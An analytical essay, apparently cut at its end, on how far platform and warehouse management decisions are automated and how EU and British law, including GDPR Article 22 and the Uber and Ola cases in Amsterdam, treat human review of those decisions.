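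There is good evidence that software issues job offers and picks without human approval, because it produces them too quickly and too often for anyone to approve. The evidence is weaker for prices. Wood cites American research in which Uber told drivers the most they could charge, based on distance, city and the supply of drivers, and he does not mention any employee approving individual fares.

The American studies that reported Uber's 4.6 cut-off also found that some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on only their last 25 or 50 trips. In some cities, drivers could get back onto the app by taking a "quality improvements course" at their own expense, so the block was in effect a suspension, even though Uber called it deactivation. The grade for suspensions applies to this older practice, which Uber says it has ended.

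The level of automation matters most, and is hardest to determine, for permanent removals. If an employee had to agree before Uber removed a driver, the decision was at level 5 on the ten-level scale. If the Dutch regulator is right that a computer removed some drivers by itself, those decisions were at level 7 or higher. Drivers would have seen the same blocked account either way.

It is also unclear how far the setting of the rate target was automated. At an Italian Amazon warehouse, the target was based on pick rates that workers had already achieved, but Wood doesn't say whether a manager chose it after looking at those figures or software recalculated it every week. Either way, the target affected everyone in the warehouse, whereas a warning affects one person.

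Warnings and dismissals normally reach the worker through a manager, though one American Amazon warehouse reportedly generated dismissals automatically. Even where a manager makes the final decision, the software has usually recorded every scan, calculated the rate and compared the worker with colleagues. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, a typical dismissal is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, but much less so in choosing and carrying out the action. A supervisor who looks only at the score accepts the software's record of the shift without checking it.

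A warehouse picker who handles 80 items an hour receives 3,200 instructions in a 40-hour week, and a manager may choose none of them. Almost all decisions in the warehouse are automated, though usually not the decision to dismiss a worker, so the label "conditional" gives the wrong impression of an ordinary working day.

Some punishments don't fit in the table, because no one makes a separate decision to impose them. In Wood's earlier research, the platforms for remote freelancers did not remove people with low scores, but their software steered work towards others. Upwork warned freelancers that they might struggle to find new clients with a score below 75 per cent. A freelancer in that position might lose most of her income without receiving a decision she could ask someone to review.

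### Whether full automation could exist

Wood defines full automation as a system in which no manager could intervene. It is hard to think of an employer whose software would qualify, because a company can always restore an account, pay compensation or switch off the server. If no system could reach the top level, we learn little about how automated existing systems are from the finding that none has.

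Wood could fairly reply that he calls full automation an ideal type, a deliberately extreme case that helps to place real ones, but that doesn't explain why he thinks artificial general intelligence might be needed. A system needs no intelligence to stop a manager from intervening, since a programmer could leave out the override button. Intelligence matters if full automation means handling every situation that a human manager handles, including a sick worker or a blocked road. That is much closer to the SAE's level 5, which requires a car to drive anywhere a person could but doesn't rule out letting passengers stop it.

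Under the SAE's definition, researchers could test for full automation by checking whether a platform ever needs an employee to deal with a late order, a crash or a disputed rating. Deliveroo and Foodora needed dispatchers for some of these problems, so they would still not count as fully automated, though that could change as software improves.

Wood's definition is more useful if it specifies who can intervene and when. Uber's head office could change the matching rules at any point, but no manager can step into a match that takes seconds. A Deliveroo rider whose score was wrong on Monday morning might get it corrected on Tuesday, by which time other riders could have booked the best shifts. The correction would then do little for the rider, who could not get back Monday's choice of shifts.

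### Having the power to intervene and using it

Wood's scale grades automation by what managers need to do and can do, not by what they actually do. Suppose two platforms each suspend 1,000 drivers in a month, 100 of them by mistake. Staff at one platform find and lift 90 of the mistaken suspensions within a day, while staff at the other have the same powers but lift only 2. Both platforms have high automation on Wood's scale, because their systems run without managers and managers can overrule them.

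One reply is that a level describes how a system works, not how well people use it. The SAE scale, for example, doesn't measure whether a driver is paying attention. This seems right, but it means nobody should cite a level as evidence of good oversight. Counting the decisions that staff reverse would help, though the count can mislead without an independent check. If a platform's staff lift only 2 suspensions out of 1,000, the software may be very accurate, or the staff may be approving nearly every suspension whether or not it is justified. Someone would have to examine a sample of the suspensions to find out which.

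Engineers have long known that people struggle in this role. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, and looked at what happens when the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described new jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A warehouse supervisor has plenty to do, but may have a similar problem. If the software handles every ordinary case and passes on only the exceptions, the supervisor gets little practice at judging what an ordinary shift looks like.

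People also intervene less when they trust the machine. *Automation*, a chapter from a textbook on human-computer interaction, describes an experiment in which people operating a simulated crane could keep using the automation or continue by hand. Their choice depended partly on how accurate they thought the automation was. An employee who believes the ratings are fair will probably let most suspensions stand, even if the ratings are unfair. The EDPS warns that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

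### Whether a driver's refusal counts as a human check

The levels in Wood's scale refer only to managers, but a job offer can correctly be given a different level if the driver is treated as the human. An Uber driver can let a trip request lapse, and the software then has to find someone else. For the driver, the offer is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the trip goes ahead only if she agrees. The same offer is at about level 8 if the human is a manager, who would have to look for it to know about it.

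Wood seems to give refusal some weight. To explain why software rarely directs workers entirely by itself, he cites the work of human dispatchers and drivers' and riders' ability to ignore instructions. Workers use this ability. Some Uber drivers switched off driver mode in neighbourhoods they considered bad, stayed in residential areas to avoid passengers coming from bars, or logged off to avoid long trips. Delivery riders in Edinburgh chose routes partly according to the risks they saw on the road. These workers had information that the software lacked, which is much of the reason for having a human check.

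But a check requires time and information, and the American drivers had 15 seconds and often did not know the fare or destination. Couriers for Caviar and Postmates, two American delivery apps, lacked information about the drop-off address, the pay and the consequences of refusing.

Refusing offers can also cost workers money. Under Uber's 80 per cent rule in Britain, a driver who received 20 offers could turn down four, and a driver earning £18 an hour would lose about £3 with each ten-minute logout. That loss might be worth it to avoid a bad trip, if the driver could tell which trips were bad. Uber Eats in Australia considered riders' acceptance rates when it evaluated them, so a refusal could also count against a rider later.

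Whether refusal is a real check therefore depends on how the platform designs the offer. A driver could stop many bad matches before they took effect if the app showed the fare and destination, allowed a minute to decide and didn't penalize refusals. Under the conditions in these studies, drivers could stop only some of them, and often couldn't work out in advance how refusing would count against them.

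Even a well-designed right to refuse would cover only part of what a manager could check. A driver judges whether a trip suits her and has no reason to consider whether the software treats other drivers fairly. Refusal also doesn't help a driver who suspects that the best trips always go to other people, because she can't refuse an offer sent to someone else. It doesn't protect her from suspension either, because a suspension takes effect without her agreement.

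## When a decision counts as solely automated

EU law may forbid a platform to suspend a driver by software alone. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that this right amounts to a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if no worker has complained.

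### The elements of Article 22

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court of Justice reads the word broadly, but the decision has to concern an individual. A platform's policy that drivers need an average rating of 4.6 is a general rule, which produces a decision when software applies it to one driver and blocks her account.

A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The engineer who wrote the rule and the manager who chose the threshold don't count as involved, because neither looked at the individual driver's case. The automated processing may include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as how likely a driver is to commit fraud.

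A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities advised companies to consider how strongly a decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes anyone. They gave denying someone a job opportunity as an example. Permanent deactivation clearly qualifies. Offering a worker one trip instead of another is much harder to classify, and Dutch courts have disagreed about it.

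Companies may automate even significant decisions in some circumstances. As Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain, the prohibition does not apply if the person has consented or if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with that person. A further exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises. A company that relies on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Both exceptions are awkward for platforms. Drivers who need the income are rarely free to withhold consent, and a company whose staff could have checked each case will struggle to show that automation was necessary. (The EU's newer Platform Work Directive bans automated termination without these exceptions.)

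Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee genuinely considers a driver's suspension before approving it. If software suspends the driver and an employee reviews the case later, the suspension is still solely automated, and the review is one of the safeguards the company must provide. An appeals desk isn't enough to make an automatic suspension lawful, because the platform also needs one of the Article 22 exceptions.

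### What a reviewer must be able to do

The 2018 guidelines came from the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under the guidelines, human involvement is meaningful only if the person who checks a decision has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data. Article 22 still applies if a company's staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result.

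Suppose that software flags a driver for fraud because she took three long detours in a week. An employee who needs a manager's permission to clear her lacks authority, and one who can clear her but doesn't know what triggers a flag lacks competence. An employee with both could still fail the test by looking only at the fraud score and not at the trip records, which might show that a bridge was closed that week.

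The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), developed this test in a draft it released for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the AP argued that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it. A company might prove that its assessors are allowed to overrule the algorithm by producing their instructions, but it would need records of actual cases to show that they do.

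The legal test and Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation can classify the same system differently. If a platform's employee approves every suspension without reviewing it, the system is still at level 5, but its decisions are solely automated in law.

### The Amsterdam cases

Drivers backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, tested Article 22 in a series of cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. They sued in Amsterdam, where both companies based their European businesses.

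In two of the three judgments the Amsterdam District Court gave in March 2021, the drivers wanted data that might prove they were employees, including information about automated decisions. The court held that they had not adequately explained why Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected them significantly. It reached the same conclusion about Ola's earning profiles, its detection of irregularities and its assignment of trips.

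The court treated Ola's automatic penalties differently. Ola's system deducted money from drivers for rides it classified as invalid, and the court found this significant because it affected drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. The company had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the processing was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had previously required such an explanation.

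The remaining judgment concerned drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the court that two team members had to agree before it deactivated an account. The drivers did not contest this description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore accepted that humans had made the decisions. Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut, but nobody had tested whether the team worked as Uber described.

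A different group of dismissed drivers soon won an order for reinstatement. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that on 14 April 2021 the court treated their dismissals as solely automated decisions and gave Uber a week to restore their accounts. This was a default judgment, in which the court accepted the drivers' account because Uber had not put forward a defence, so it is weak evidence of how Uber actually made its decisions. In another case decided within weeks of this one, the same court accepted Uber's account because the drivers didn't dispute it.

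The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the evidence more closely in three judgments of 4 April 2023. Uber maintained that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation case, the court was not persuaded because Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to remove them. It concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

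The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the Kraków team's work mattered, but did not find that the team never opened a file. A company with conscientious reviewers could therefore lose because its records are poor, and detailed records might let a company win even if its reviewers are careless. The decision also depended on the facts of individual cases. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, notes that the court refused one driver's request while granting most of the others.

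The appeal court also took a different view of several ordinary management functions.

| Process | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber matches drivers with riders | Significant effect not shown | Automated decision under Article 22 |
| Uber removes drivers for alleged fraud | Humans made the decisions | Solely automated, though one driver's request failed |
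| Ola builds earning profiles | Significant effect not shown | Automated decision under Article 22 |
| Ola assigns trips | Significant effect not shown | Automated decision under Article 22 |

The appeal court also counted Uber's calculation of prices and driver ratings as automated decisions, along with Ola's "fraud probability score". Lomas's TechCrunch report on the judgments, *The Netherlands* (2023), describes the outcome as largely a win for the drivers.

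Matching drivers to trips shows why the two courts could disagree. Suppose a driver completes 20 trips a night at an average of €10 each. If the software starts sending her trips that average €9, she loses only about €1 per trip, but €20 a night. A court that considers one match at a time will probably find the effect trivial, while a court that considers how the system allocates work will see that she has lost a tenth of her income. The second approach seems better suited to a dispatch system, since a driver never experiences a match in isolation, but it makes it harder to say which decision a human would have to check.

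The companies also argued that explaining their software would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court ruled that they could disclose part of the information, and that withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate. In the deactivation case, it required Uber to disclose the factors in each decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The EU Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

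Drivers had won the right to an explanation, but in October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order to provide one in the cases of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the penalties would grow by €4,000 for each further day of delay.

The drivers had asked for information in these appeals, so the court had to decide whether Article 22 covered Uber's and Ola's systems, but not whether the companies had broken its prohibition or could rely on an exception. The court held that workers have a right to meaningful information about a system's logic only if the decision is solely automated, which worries Metikoš. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

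Under the Dutch reading, an employer avoids both the prohibition and this duty to explain the software by having a person make the final decision, even if the process was mostly automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading for that reason. The objection is strong, since a worker may need to know how the software works to prove that the human's role was symbolic.

### The 2026 fine against Uber

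The AP went further than the appeal court and found that Uber had broken the prohibition. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision of 17 August 2026, which it published four days later. The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, had taken to the French authority, the CNIL. The AP led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

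The decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Fraud suspicions arose, for example, when the software flagged a driver for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

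In the earlier litigation, the parties argued over whether Uber's reviewers did enough. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority, the AP, found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decision-making process, so the AP did not have to decide how much authority or information a reviewer needs. Its fraud finding is compatible with the finding about the Kraków team, because it covers only temporary blocks and the team worked on permanent removals. Software could have suspended a driver on its own before the team considered whether to remove him.

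Uber disputes different elements of Article 22 for different kinds of block. It told Reuters that suspensions for fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. Here Uber is mainly arguing that the effects were not significant. That argument has some force when a driver is blocked for ten minutes at a quiet time, but much less when a driver loses a Saturday night's work. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, emphasised that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

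Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals for low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber no longer removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone. If Uber's denial is accurate, there should be records of an employee considering each driver before removal, and the appeal may depend on whether Uber can produce them.

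Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because, it says, the practices affected few drivers. Its figure of 126 removals over low ratings covers only 2021 and leaves out everyone suspended over suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own count of the drivers affected. The authority based the amount on Uber's size. The GDPR caps fines at 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which would make the cap €1.78 billion, and the fine is a little under half of that.

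The AP says the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final judgment by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published its notice. The amount could easily change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

Drivers are also challenging the software that distributes work and sets pay. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from a Dutch court summons, a foundation claims that Uber's automated pay-setting and trip allocation both violate Article 22. It seeks compensation for drivers in seven countries, including the Netherlands, France and Britain.

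In a preliminary estimate commissioned by the foundation, the consultancy Oxera found that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The data came from access requests, and drivers who file those may not be typical. No court has ruled on these claims. If a court accepts them, Uber will have to defend decisions that software makes in seconds, and it could hardly rely on human approval for them.

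### When a score is already the decision

All of these cases involve software that acts on a driver directly. In a warehouse, software often produces a score and a supervisor takes the next step. Since a 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, the supervisor's involvement is a less reliable sign that a human is in charge.

The ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that its clients made the decisions. Two years before the ruling, Gellert and colleagues had thought one could argue that Article 22 would not apply when a bank employee refused a loan on a system's recommendation.

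The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It relied on evidence that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not know enough about the calculation to give one.

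The same reasoning could apply to a picker's productivity score. Suppose software flags 50 workers in a month for low pick rates. One supervisor warns 49 of them after glancing at the score. Another asks each worker what happened, discovers that 15 were moving bins or training colleagues, and drops those cases. The second supervisor is making the decisions, but the first draws strongly on the score, so the score may count as the decision even though a human delivered every warning.

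The comparison may be weaker because SCHUFA sent its score to another company, while a warehouse operator usually calculates and uses its own. A worker can then direct every question to the employer, so the gap that concerned the court is smaller. This may not help the employer much, because the first supervisor also routinely adopts the software's output, which the regulators' guidelines already treat as no involvement. A stronger defence is that a single warning may not affect a worker significantly. That defence weakens if three warnings lead to dismissal, and it no longer applies if the supervisor dismisses workers based on the score.

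A count of reversals can mislead, so a court would probably want to know what the supervisor saw and did before issuing each warning. If the score itself is the decision, the employer needs an exception to the prohibition when the software produces the score, and a conversation with the worker a week later is too late to provide one.

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied Article 22 to a score that affected workers without a supervisor's involvement. It fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian delivery company, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software gave riders an "excellence score" that determined who could book shifts first. The Garante held that this was automated decision-making with significant effects because it gave riders access to work or denied it. It also found that Foodinho had not given riders adequate ways to obtain human intervention or contest the outcome.

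The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024 for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery. It again found that riders could not properly contest automated decisions, including those about shifts and orders. On the Garante's reasoning, losing access to work can itself be a decision, even if no one separately decided to punish the rider or told them about it.

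### Britain's new wording and the EU's proposal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and later used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to rewrite Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

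The wording brings British law closer to the European regulators' guidelines, but failing the test has milder consequences. The Act removes the general prohibition and keeps strict limits mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, a company must inform people, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A platform in London may therefore be able to suspend a driver automatically if it offers her a proper review afterwards. Whether the decision is solely automated matters mostly because it determines whether she is entitled to that review.

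In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the article's individual right with a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. PPC Land described the text as still unsettled in August 2026, so the existing Article 22 continued to apply.

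PPC Land suggests that the proposed text would have changed the case against Uber. Uber would have had a stronger argument on suspected fraud, because it could say that its contracts with drivers require it to block fraudsters immediately, whether or not staff are available to check. It would still have had to show that the automatic blocks were necessary for those contracts. That would be difficult for blocks based on low ratings, because these build up over hundreds of trips, leaving ample time for an employee to review the driver's record.

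## How much human reviewers change in practice

A company's legal position may depend on whether its reviewers influence decisions, but reviewers could change hundreds of suspensions at random without making review effective. Effective review leaves fewer wrong decisions than the software would have made by itself, so showing that review is effective requires an independent way to tell which decisions were wrong. Little of the research on algorithmic management includes one. Much of it relies on interviews, which can show how people use their power to intervene and what stops them, but not how often they are right.

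### Two invented examples

In this invented example, good and bad review produce the same number of overturned decisions. Software at each of two warehouses flags 1,000 workers for a warning, and reviewers at each overturn 48 flags.

| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that were wrong | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers overturned | 30 | 45 |
| Correct flags that reviewers overturned | 18 | 3 |
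| All overturned flags | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong flags left standing | 70 | 5 |

Reviewers override the software at the same rate, 4.8 per cent, at both warehouses. But reviewers at A catch only 30 per cent of the software's mistakes, leaving 70 workers with warnings they don't deserve, while those at B catch 90 per cent, leaving 5. Review reduces total errors from 100 to 88 at A and from 50 to 8 at B, counting the workers whom reviewers wrongly cleared.

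Review could even add errors. If A's reviewers had overturned 10 wrong flags and 38 correct ones, the override rate would still be 4.8 per cent, but there would be 128 errors instead of 100. (This treats an undeserved warning and a missed one as equally bad, which few workers would accept.)

We can also learn from how much time reviewers have for each case. In a second invented example, a platform's software flags 2,000 drivers a day for suspected fraud, and five reviewers work seven hours each. That gives them 63 seconds per driver to open the file, look at the trips, decide and record the result. If a proper check takes six minutes, they can do 350 a day, and the platform would need 29 reviewers to check everyone.

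The platform could reply that most cases are easy. If 1,800 of them took only 30 seconds each, reviewers would have six minutes for each of the other 200. That division of time is reasonable if somebody can tell which cases are easy. But if the software sorts cases by confidence score, a driver whom it wrongly flags for fraud with a high score gets only a 30-second review.

### What warehouse supervisors correct

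*Technology and the labour process* (Nataraj, 2025), a study of Indian e-commerce warehouses, notes that researchers disagree about whether digital monitoring makes human supervisors unnecessary. At Amazon's American warehouses, supervisors still have a lot to decide. In interviews with Cheon and Erickson, workers described a record called "time off task", which builds up when a worker goes more than a few minutes without a scan. The worker then has to explain the gap to a manager, who can clear the record or let it stand. One worker said that more than two hours of it would bring instant dismissal.

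The record is sometimes wrong. Scanners log people out without warning, and a conveyor breakdown can lower the figures of workers who could do nothing about it. Managers correct such mistakes, but not reliably. One worker said that when managers asked about 20 minutes of inactivity, they sometimes believed the explanation and sometimes blamed the worker and gave a verbal warning. Another worker, wrongly logged as having taken an hour's break, felt lucky to get on well with her managers because the same error could cause trouble for other people.

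Human involvement is real when a manager can save a worker from a penalty by editing the data. It is also arbitrary if two workers with the same faulty record get different results because one is on better terms with the boss. Managers do not always edit the data for the workers' benefit, either. One worker described managers who hid hours in the system to make their own throughput figures look better.

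Managers who check only low scores will also miss scores that are wrongly high. One picker printed out the barcodes of items and shelves and scanned them while standing in one place, which raised her rate. Another worker, who shelved books, would scan one copy of a book ten times and then put ten copies away together. Such tricks could make an honest colleague look slow, but they would not trigger an alert for anyone to review.

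Each of the 16 interviewees worked at a different warehouse, across 12 states, and none was a manager. Cheon and Erickson recruited them from online communities where workers often discussed their struggles with the rate, so the sample may overrepresent bad experiences.

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* draws on interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 in 2018–19 and 12 in 2023–25. Many of them distrusted the software's forecasts of how much work was coming. One put the error rate at 40 or 50 per cent. Another complained that the forecasts didn't account for rainy summers in Germany, which everyone in the warehouse knew brought more orders. Some managers kept their own spreadsheets and arranged overtime or leave accordingly, without telling their superiors.

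These managers often overrode the software and said it helped, but they did so secretly, so their superiors couldn't learn from it. Suppose the software forecasts 100,000 items and 140,000 arrive. If the managers have quietly arranged overtime, everything ships on time and the plan seems to head office to have worked. The study concludes that such fixes make the system look more reliable than it is. An auditor who counted official overrides at these warehouses might find hardly any and wrongly infer that the forecasts were good.

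The managers also softened the system's judgements of individual workers. They could disregard a report if, for example, someone's computer had broken, and one of them preferred to ask a slow worker what had gone wrong without quoting the numbers. But one manager said that the extra work and explaining made it impossible to keep up. Intervening could also be risky. A manager who had often sided with employees against the rules lost the support of the human resources department, and another got a reprimand for asking questions in a meeting.

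The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and acknowledge that this may over-represent frustrated managers. They also sought out managers who did not fit the pattern, and checked what they heard against company documents and dashboards. Still, a study of managers alone can't establish whether workers felt protected, just as Cheon and Erickson could not ask managers why they had rejected an excuse. *Lost in Automation* (2025) is better suited to comparing managers' and workers' accounts because it draws on 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers. They worked at three Spanish dark stores, which are shops closed to the public where staff pack online orders.

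Platforms may have nobody in a position to make these quiet corrections, whereas a warehouse picker whose scanner logged her out can at least tell someone who was in the building. *The Ghost of Middle Management* argues that platform companies eliminate middle managers' roles entirely, replace them only imperfectly with software, and leave workers to do the remaining tasks unpaid.

### People who intervene before the software is used

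In the German logistics company that Krzywdzinski and colleagues studied, people made the biggest difference before the software produced any results. The company employs more than 10,000 people and used sensors, some worn by workers, to record how people moved through their tasks. The software could monitor individuals in real time, but the company could not use it that way because of an agreement with its works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German workplaces. Under the agreement, workers could refuse to take part, the data had to be anonymous, and the company could not take measurements during breaks.

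The system there gave supervisors no individual scores, so they never had to judge whether a worker's score was fair. This protects workers better than a review could, because it doesn't rely on a busy person noticing a mistake.

The software did not recommend anything, so process engineers interpreted the results. They worked through around 500 charts per project, looking for bottlenecks and throwing out implausible measurements, then suggested changes such as a new packaging machine or a different layout. The workers had helped to identify problems before the measurements began, but they had no part in the analysis and thought of themselves mainly as objects of measurement.

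The findings come from 16 interviews, two days of observation, and company workshops and documents. Krzywdzinski and colleagues say they cannot tell how common such an arrangement is. The arrangement also depended on German law, which requires a works council's approval for technology that could monitor performance. An agreement like this one would have prevented most of the American and Polish managers' difficulties, but an employer without a works council has much less reason to sign one.

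Agreements of this kind can also cover the target itself, which reviewers of individual cases rarely touch. Workers in the online communities that Cheon and Erickson observed reported a standard of just over 200 items an hour for new pickers, rising to 420 in peak season. A supervisor could check every warning carefully and still enforce a pace that hurts people. This may partly explain why EPRS (2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that algorithmic management often intensifies work despite human oversight, even though most of the tools only assist managers.

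### Amazon's automated dismissals

The best-known case of dismissal by software became public in April 2019, when the technology site The Verge published *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019). In the letter, signed the year before, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company had dismissed "hundreds" of employees at one warehouse for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. According to the letter, the system tracked each person's rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process.

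*Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, Slashdot's partial repost of the article, gives Amazon's figure of roughly 300 full-time workers dismissed for inefficiency at the Baltimore warehouse over 13 months. The site had about 2,500 full-time employees by 2019, so the dismissal rate was around 11 per cent a year. The risk to any one worker may have been lower, because warehouses have high turnover and more than 2,500 people probably worked there during that period.

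Amazon said that dismissals had fallen over the previous two years, in Baltimore and elsewhere, and that it offered retraining to the slowest 5 per cent of workers, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*.

The letter and Amazon's reply are compatible if supervisors could stop a dismissal but did not have to approve it. The reports don't give the number of dismissals that supervisors stopped, so it is unclear how much they protected workers. About 300 people would have lost their jobs whether the software generated 310 dismissals and supervisors stopped 10, or it generated 600 and they stopped half.

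Even that number would leave out some of what supervisors did. If a manager accepts a worker's explanation for a 20-minute gap, the worker may stay below the threshold, so the software never generates a dismissal to override. Supervisors in Baltimore might therefore have had more influence than the letter suggests, through their everyday handling of the records rather than any review of dismissals. The figures are eight years old, and Amazon may have changed the process since.

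### What managers told the OECD

For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Managers reported that algorithmic management tools often improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. They also worried about unclear accountability, inadequate protection of workers' health, and difficulty following the tools' logic.

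A manager who can't follow how a tool reached a score can still overrule the score, but only on a hunch or on facts from outside the system, such as that the worker spent the morning training someone. She also has little basis for saying that the tool improved her decision. If she adopts its bad recommendations along with its good ones, her decisions will look consistent and well supported to her.

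The findings do not apply equally to every kind of tool or country. According to the OECD, 40 per cent of managers in France, 27 per cent in Italy and 11 per cent in Japan worked for firms that used software to evaluate workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* describes evaluation tools as highly prevalent only in the United States.

In the same survey, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC has an interest in this point because it wants collective bargaining, but the distinction matters because managers who use a score will notice different mistakes from the workers who receive it.

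### When people depart from instructions

Retailers and warehouse operators can test overrides more easily than a platform can test its suspensions, because they can measure success by profit or packing time. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that profitability fell by almost 6 per cent when merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, where past data is a poor guide, but they also overrode it on mature products, where it was usually right.

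A retailer that banned all overrides would have lost the merchants' knowledge of new products. A better rule would let people override the software where they are likely to have information it lacks. In a warehouse, that probably includes breakdowns, injuries and indirect tasks, but not an impression that somebody is lazy.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses in China. Software told the packers which box to use, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Sometimes they knew better than the software, and in other cases its solution was too fiddly to carry out, so they took a bigger box. Overall, these departures slowed packing.

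The researchers trained a model to predict which orders the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the software's instructions for those orders in advance rather than trying to make the packers obey. In a randomised experiment, the share of these orders that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and the average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Alibaba could do this only because it had a record of each time a packer departed from the instructions. The Polish managers hid their departures, so Amazon's forecasters had no comparable record to learn from.

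Neither experiment tested decisions about discipline. A merchant who stocks the wrong part soon sees that it hasn't sold, but a supervisor who upholds an unfair warning may never find out, because the worker leaves or stops arguing. Supervisors therefore have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Automation bias

People who work with automation often give its suggestions too much weight, a tendency researchers call automation bias. They may follow wrong advice even when they have the evidence to reject it, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and medicine.

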